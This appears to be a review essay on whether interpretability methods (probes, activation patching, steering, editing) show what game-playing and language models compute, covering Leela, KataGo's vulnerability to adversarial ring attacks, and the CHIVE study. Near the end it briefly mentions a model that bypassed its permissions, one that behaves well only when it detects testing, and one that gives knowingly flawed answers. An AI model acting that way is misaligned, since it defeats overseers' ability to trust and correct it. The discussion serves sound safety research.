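A program has a concept in a game if it applies the concept correctly across positions, including unusual ones. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) use a similar standard for Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, where understanding a concept means recognising it on the board and exploiting it in play. A probe that predicts the concept in ordinary positions is weaker evidence, because the program may not use the information, or the information may be wrong in positions the probe wasn't tested on.

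### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. A search uses both to guide which continuations it tries. Each trial is called a visit, and the program usually plays the move with the most visits. Training then adjusts the policy to match the results of the search.

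McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the AlphaZero network. They took many of their concept definitions from conventional chess engines, which contain formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They trained linear probes at every block of the network and at many points in its training to find where and when each concept became decodable.

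Probes predicted many of the concepts better from the activations than from the board, so the network had computed something relevant to them. Many concepts emerged at about the same early stage of training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The researchers also predicted the value output from the concepts. Early in training, that output depended mainly on material (the pieces each side had left), while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

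McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so the results don't establish that AlphaZero uses king safety to judge positions.

### A future move in Leela's activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went further by changing activations. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, using only its policy network and no search. Unlike Othello-GPT, this network takes the board as input. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activation in every layer.

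In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. If Leela looks ahead, the activation at h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed one detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, which presumably relied on simpler cues. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

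In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that one link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

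Together these results are good evidence that Leela uses a representation of a future move. But the researchers selected the 22,500 puzzles, each with a single best line, because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves as well. The probe's accuracy at the seventh move was low, though better than on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it had computed something about both. Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

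### Solutions lost in the last layers

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often looks far enough ahead even in puzzles it fails, although a failure naturally suggests that it didn't.

Sandmann and colleagues read a move from every layer of a chess network by switching off the computation in all later layers and passing the result to the network's own output step. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 2,268 at the final output. In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer gave the right move and the final output did not. In a set of 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 45.6% led to checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

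A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier layer solved it, so some of these solutions could be lucky. A layer that simply favours checks and captures will sometimes find a sacrifice without calculating its consequences. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the last layer's attention step, when only one small network remained.

Look-ahead also seemed to work on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on them, patching showed the same pattern, and the probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers then cut the single attention link that Jenner and colleagues had found, using only forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer preferred the right move. This removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of those puzzles,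 so look-ahead contributed to at least some of the solutions that the network later discarded.

In most forgotten puzzles the solution was a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To find out what changed between layers, the researchers measured how much each layer's preferred moves would improve some property c of the position, such as king safety:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

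The sum is over all legal moves m, and π(m) is the probability the layer gives to m. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Steering the network to put less weight on those threats raised its success rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

The 71.7% shows that caution affects the model's choice of move, but it doesn't measure how many solutions the model had found and then rejected because of caution. The same steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Since puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, a push towards risk would help even when no earlier layer had found the solution.

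Training on the forgotten puzzles would have rewarded the solution rather than the safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The last layer is useful overall, since the network's rating drops from 2,268 to 1,670 without it. The layer seems to apply a preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games, to positions where that preference is wrong.

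Better behavioural tests would also have cast doubt on the idea that Leela couldn't solve these puzzles. Its value output rated the position after the right move above the position after its chosen move in 97.0% of cases. But that comparison runs the network on each new position, so only the internal evidence shows that Leela had already computed much of the solution when it chose the wrong move.

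### Hex: probes and forced wins

Lovering and colleagues tested the same concepts with probes and in play. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One basic concept is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour that don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

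The researchers studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 × 9 board. They trained probes to detect nine concepts and compared their accuracy with that of probes on scrambled boards. Scrambling moved each cell to a fixed new place, which preserved the information but destroyed the patterns. For the behavioural tests, they built positions in which the program would lose unless it used the concept being tested, for example by completing a bridge that the opponent had just attacked.

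By the end of training, probes could detect the seven concepts that help a player connect pieces, and the program could use all seven to win. Its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. These results don't conflict, because the probes read only the network, while the program chooses its moves with the help of search. Search can discover that a move wins by trying it, and the network then learns to imitate the search. The earlier improvement in play therefore doesn't have to mean that the program used concepts it didn't yet represent.

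The other two concepts concern cells that a player shouldn't fill. A dead cell, for example, can't affect the result whoever fills it. The fully trained program still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests. Its training objective offers an explanation:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v the network's prediction of it, π(m) and p(m) are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move m, and the last term penalises large weights θ. The formula doesn't reward quick wins. A program that is sure to win loses nothing by filling a dead cell, so that move isn't good evidence that it fails to recognise dead cells. Passing the test also requires a preference for efficient play, the kind of extra demand that Millière and Rathkopf warn about. But probes detected these two concepts less well too, so the network may also represent them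 poorly.

Lovering and colleagues note that they didn't test whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board. They also note that one general rule, blocking a chain that is about to win, could describe the right move in all of their forced positions.

### Liberties, living groups and rings

The most important evidence about the Go program KataGo came from its play. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, which the opponent can't fill at the same time.

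For example, eight black stones in a ring around one empty point, in the middle of an otherwise empty board, have 13 liberties, 12 outside and one inside. If White fills the 12 outside points, White can play in the centre and capture the whole ring, so having one eye doesn't keep the ring alive.

The cyclic attack uses a much larger ring with an enemy group inside it. For example, a black ring might surround a living white group while other white stones surround the ring. If the ring has four liberties left and no room for two eyes, White can capture it in four more moves unless Black breaks out first. A human amateur can see the danger, but KataGo often plays elsewhere.

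Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the attack by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After they blocked that trick, a new attacker learned to build rings of stones. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it loses to human amateurs, so its success depends on a particular weakness in KataGo.

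More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. In eight of ten positions that it had misplayed with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. In five positions from games that it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the program's games. The player built a small group, let KataGo surround it, surrounded the resulting ring, and cut off its escape before KataGo defended. The attack won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones. The weakness therefore isn't tied to one memorised sequence of moves.

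### What KataGo's activations showed

During these games, KataGo usually predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, often until one move before it lost the ring. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete on one and broken on the other. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (sets of activations that cover the whole board) differed strongly. These channels also differed in much the same way between the original KataGo and a version trained to resist the attack.

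The network therefore responds differently to closed and broken rings, but this doesn't mean that it recognises the danger. The channels might encode the mistaken judgement that a closed ring is safe. To test this, researchers could patch the channels from the broken-ring board into a run on the closed-ring board. If KataGo's confidence then fell to a realistic level, the channels would be part of the cause of its overconfidence, but if nothing changed, they would only reflect whether the ring is closed.

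### Retrained versions and new attackers

If KataGo lost to ring attacks only because it had seen too few rings in training, training on more of them should help. In December 2022, its developers began using ring positions as the starting point for some training games, and the original attacker soon stopped being effective. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

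| Defended program | Visits per move | Games lost to a new cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attacks used rings of different sizes or with different shapes inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what the retrained programs had learned from one variant did not carry over to the next. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring, but not the general rule for when a ring is alive.

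The last row shows a test of an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. Such a network might evaluate a group by adding up local counts of liberties. This works for a line of stones, but around a ring it could count the same liberties more than once. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction. Their program was also vulnerable, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Self-play is another possible cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may seldom have to defend a ring.

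The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker that won 81% of games against the repeatedly retrained program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so these results don't show how vulnerable later versions are.

### What a probe for group safety would have revealed

The chess probes and the Go attacks concern different programs, so their results don't contradict each other. But the Go results show what could go wrong if someone inferred from a successful probe that a program has a concept.

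Suppose that, before anyone knew of the attack, a researcher had trained a probe on KataGo's activations to predict which groups would survive, using positions from ordinary games. The probe would probably have done very well, since KataGo is already trained to predict a similar property, who will own each point on the board. Large rings in danger are rare. If one test position in a thousand contained such a ring and the probe misjudged all of them, its accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The score would show that group safety can be decoded from the activations in ordinary positions, but it would not reveal a problem with rings.

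A held-out test could have exposed the problem, but only if the researcher had thought to include rings. Even then, if the probe classified doomed rings as safe, it might be reflecting KataGo's own error or failing on unfamiliar positions. If a probe trained on rings classified them correctly, it might be using the difference in layer 26, which KataGo itself apparently doesn't process correctly.

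The evidence so far suggests that KataGo has a concept of group safety that works in ordinary play but is wrong for many large rings. Its value output is wrong on these rings, and in some positions even a billion visits of search don't correct it. In Leela's forgotten chess puzzles, by contrast, the value output usually favoured the solution, and enough search recovered it. Reading KataGo's ownership prediction layer by layer could test this explanation. If a middle layer correctly predicted that the ring was lost, KataGo would be discarding a correct judgement, as Leela does.

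## When the internal methods mislead: baselines, interventions and direct comparisons

A high probe score can hide errors on rare cases, such as KataGo's large rings. It can also be weak evidence about the network being probed, because a probe trained on enough examples may learn the task from any activations that identify the input.

### Probes that learn random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang first trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to name each word's part of speech. They then trained probes on a control task, for which they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. A word kept its label in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real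 task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units learned random labels almost as well as grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy on grammar is weak evidence of what ELMo had computed. Accounting for selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from it.

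Selectivity isn't a clean measure of memorisation, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a single label, which removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the network being probed had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

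A selective probe can still find information that the model doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still decoded tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

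In an artificial version of the task, the network had to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still identify which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Networks whose activations had fewer dimensions kept less of this information, so some of what probes find may be there only because the network has room to store it.

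### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two limits. The floor is the score a classifier reaches from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the measure on small networks trained to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. The probe's target was the total weight the studies should receive. The floor, which used only each study's reported margin of error, was 0.01. The ceiling was 0.82 and the probe scored 0.64, so it recovered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 of the headroom.

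On a different kind of data, which contained less information about the target, the probe's score fell to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen to 0.47 and the floor had risen to 0.09, so the recovered share was 0.82, about the same as before. The lower score alone could have been mistaken for a worse representation in the network.

Some published claims look stronger after this treatment. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier that sees only the wording can reach 0.97 to 0.99, so a high score there is little evidence that a probe detects truth. But when Marks and Tegmark's probes were transferred from those statements to statements about Spanish translations, they reached 0.97, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.49, about chance. The probes therefore closed 94% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The map of places worldwide and the "mine" and "theirs" coding in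 Othello also held up.

The claims about a map of New York and a black-and-white Othello board became weaker. So did a claim that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama 2's activations. Those probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores can't show whether the model represents them.

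The result depends on what the researcher counts as simple input, and a floor set too low makes the probe look better than it is. For the language models, Garg also had to assume a ceiling of 1. Even if a probe recovers all the headroom between floor and ceiling, this shows only that the information is present.

### A patch that opens an unused path

Patching tests whether information is used, but it can create the effect it seems to discover. The danger arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

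y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, and only h₃ passes the input on.

Now suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, a path that is dormant in normal runs. Because h₃ is still 1, the patch has not replaced the network's record of its input, although the output makes it look as if it had.

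Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. To do this, it tracks which name came first. The researchers trained a direction in layer 8 so that patching it would make the model favour "John", and measured how much of the gap between the two names' scores the patch removed.

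| What they patched in layer 8 | Gap removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the layer's small network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations of that small network | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the layer's output | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching all of the small network's activations had no useful effect, although they include the direction that removed almost half of the gap when patched on its own. Patching everything keeps the activations consistent with one another, while patching one direction creates a combination that the model never produces. The direction in the layer's output passed further checks, so the method can also find information that the model uses.

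In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that such effects reflect how networks spread information over many units and are not illusions. They also apply the subtraction test to h₃, the value that carries the signal in the tiny network. After they remove its disconnected part, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a good direction.

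They get that result because they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patches normally use a direction of length 1, and at that length both h₃ and the misleading direction give 5. This happens because the tiny network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. At length 1, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

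Wu and colleagues regard a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because their searches in another model reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of almost half the gap substantial, because several components contribute to the answer. On either view, this patch is no evidence that the small network in layer 8 tracks the order of the names.

### Broken text and hidden backups

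Steering can also move activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such activations can trigger computations that never occur in ordinary runs. In a constructed example, the same intervention has no visible effect in one context and reverses the output in another. The paper recommends reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in several contexts.

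Strong enough steering makes a model's text incoherent, as happened when researchers raised the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen3-1.7B. A drop in disclaimers is then hard to interpret, because the model is producing fewer coherent sentences of any kind. It helps to count only coherent answers and to compare the results with steering along random directions that distort the activations equally.

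Ablation can make an important component look useless. Makelov and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that some components are inactive until another one fails. Suppose component A normally supplies "Paris" and component B takes over only when A is missing. A researcher who removes A still gets "Paris" and may conclude that A does nothing. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but the researcher would have to suspect B first.

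### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the expectation that the layer storing a fact is the best place to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of patching.

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
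2. The researchers add noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. They restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers are taken to carry.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer to make the model state a chosen falsehood. At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

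ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and stricter measures of success. Even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

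They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what another supplies. Makelov and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that such an edit can work by opening a dormant path. Under either explanation, tracing could still correctly show where information travels in a normal run. But many studies have tested a claim about location by editing that location, and a successful edit there is weak evidence if an edit elsewhere would have worked as well.

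### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, compared internal tools with simply reading a model's text. They built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and finds its cause by editing the prompt.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled it.

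Each experiment yielded a claim that a particular edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating model had selected them for testing. The researchers asked another model, the predictor, to judge 1,294 such claims about Gemma.

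The predictor received the transcript in every run. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUC for three predictors.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
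|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. More calls, more tokens and better instructions made no difference, and the tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either.

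The predictors sometimes used the interpretability tools, with mixed results. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer whose name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. In another case, the descriptions showed that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation of a piece of code, and the predictor corrected its guess.

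These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see, but not the connection between them. In a subset that the researchers examined, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The comparison leaves out steering and patching because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. The kinds of tool it does test had helped in earlier work on models with an implanted secret or quirk. In those models, a concept absent from the prompt can stand out in the activations, but nothing comparable stands out when an ordinary feature of the prompt causes the behaviour.

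Some defenders of these tools value them for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took four discoveries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made with natural language autoencoders, including the planned rhyme, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes from a description of the behaviour alone. For each discovery, the cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, a guess that a model plans its rhymes still needs confirming, and interventions provided that confirmation.

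The result bears on Anthropic's own safety reports, which state, for example, that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In a summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had not viewed doing so as legitimate. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

### Does interpretability need behaviour?

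Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that internal methods can't by themselves establish what a model believes, wants or intends. Applied to belief, their argument is roughly as follows.

1. To show that a model believes something, researchers must rule out similar states, such as merely accepting it for practical purposes.
2. Belief responds to evidence and stays stable across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake.
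3. Distinguishing them therefore requires observing the system while evidence, stakes and setting vary.
4. Probes and similar methods, as researchers now use them, examine a candidate state in isolation from such variation.
5. Therefore these methods can't establish belief unless researchers ground them in behaviour across many contexts.

A lawyer who accepts in court that a client is innocent, but wouldn't bet on it, illustrates the second premise. A probe that fires on "the client is innocent" in court transcripts would not show whether the lawyer believes the claim or only accepts it.

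Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which sense objects through electric fields. Scientists had mapped the fishes' responses to signals covering the whole body. They didn't realise that prey produce narrow signals until they watched the fish hunt. Testing those signals revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it describes current practice rather than a limit of the methods. Researchers could raise the stakes in a prompt, leave the evidence unchanged, and check whether an internal truth signal moves. The argument shows that internal studies need varied contexts, but researchers could still use internal measurements in each one. Behaviour is still needed, because a state counts as a belief in the ordinary sense only if it influences what the model does.

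Friedman and Duede go further and argue that many practical questions about trust and safety need no account of mental states. They recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. The best reply is that some behaviour can't be tested so severely. In a discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the CHIVE researchers gives the example of a model that refrains from serious harm because it has silently recognised that it is being tested. One could make the test more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. A model might also give subtly flawed answers that no human can catch but that it internally represents as flawed.

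Rare behaviour poses a similar problem. CHIVE investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, researchers would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, and many more to learn what causes it. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, in which case more samples of the same test would not help.

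These cases show the limits of behavioural tests, but they don't show that internal tools work beyond those limits. CHIVE tested the tools on questions with checkable answers and found that they added nothing beyond the transcript. Relying on the same tools for causal claims that nobody can check would be risky unless they first succeed on checkable cases that closely resemble the uncheckable ones.
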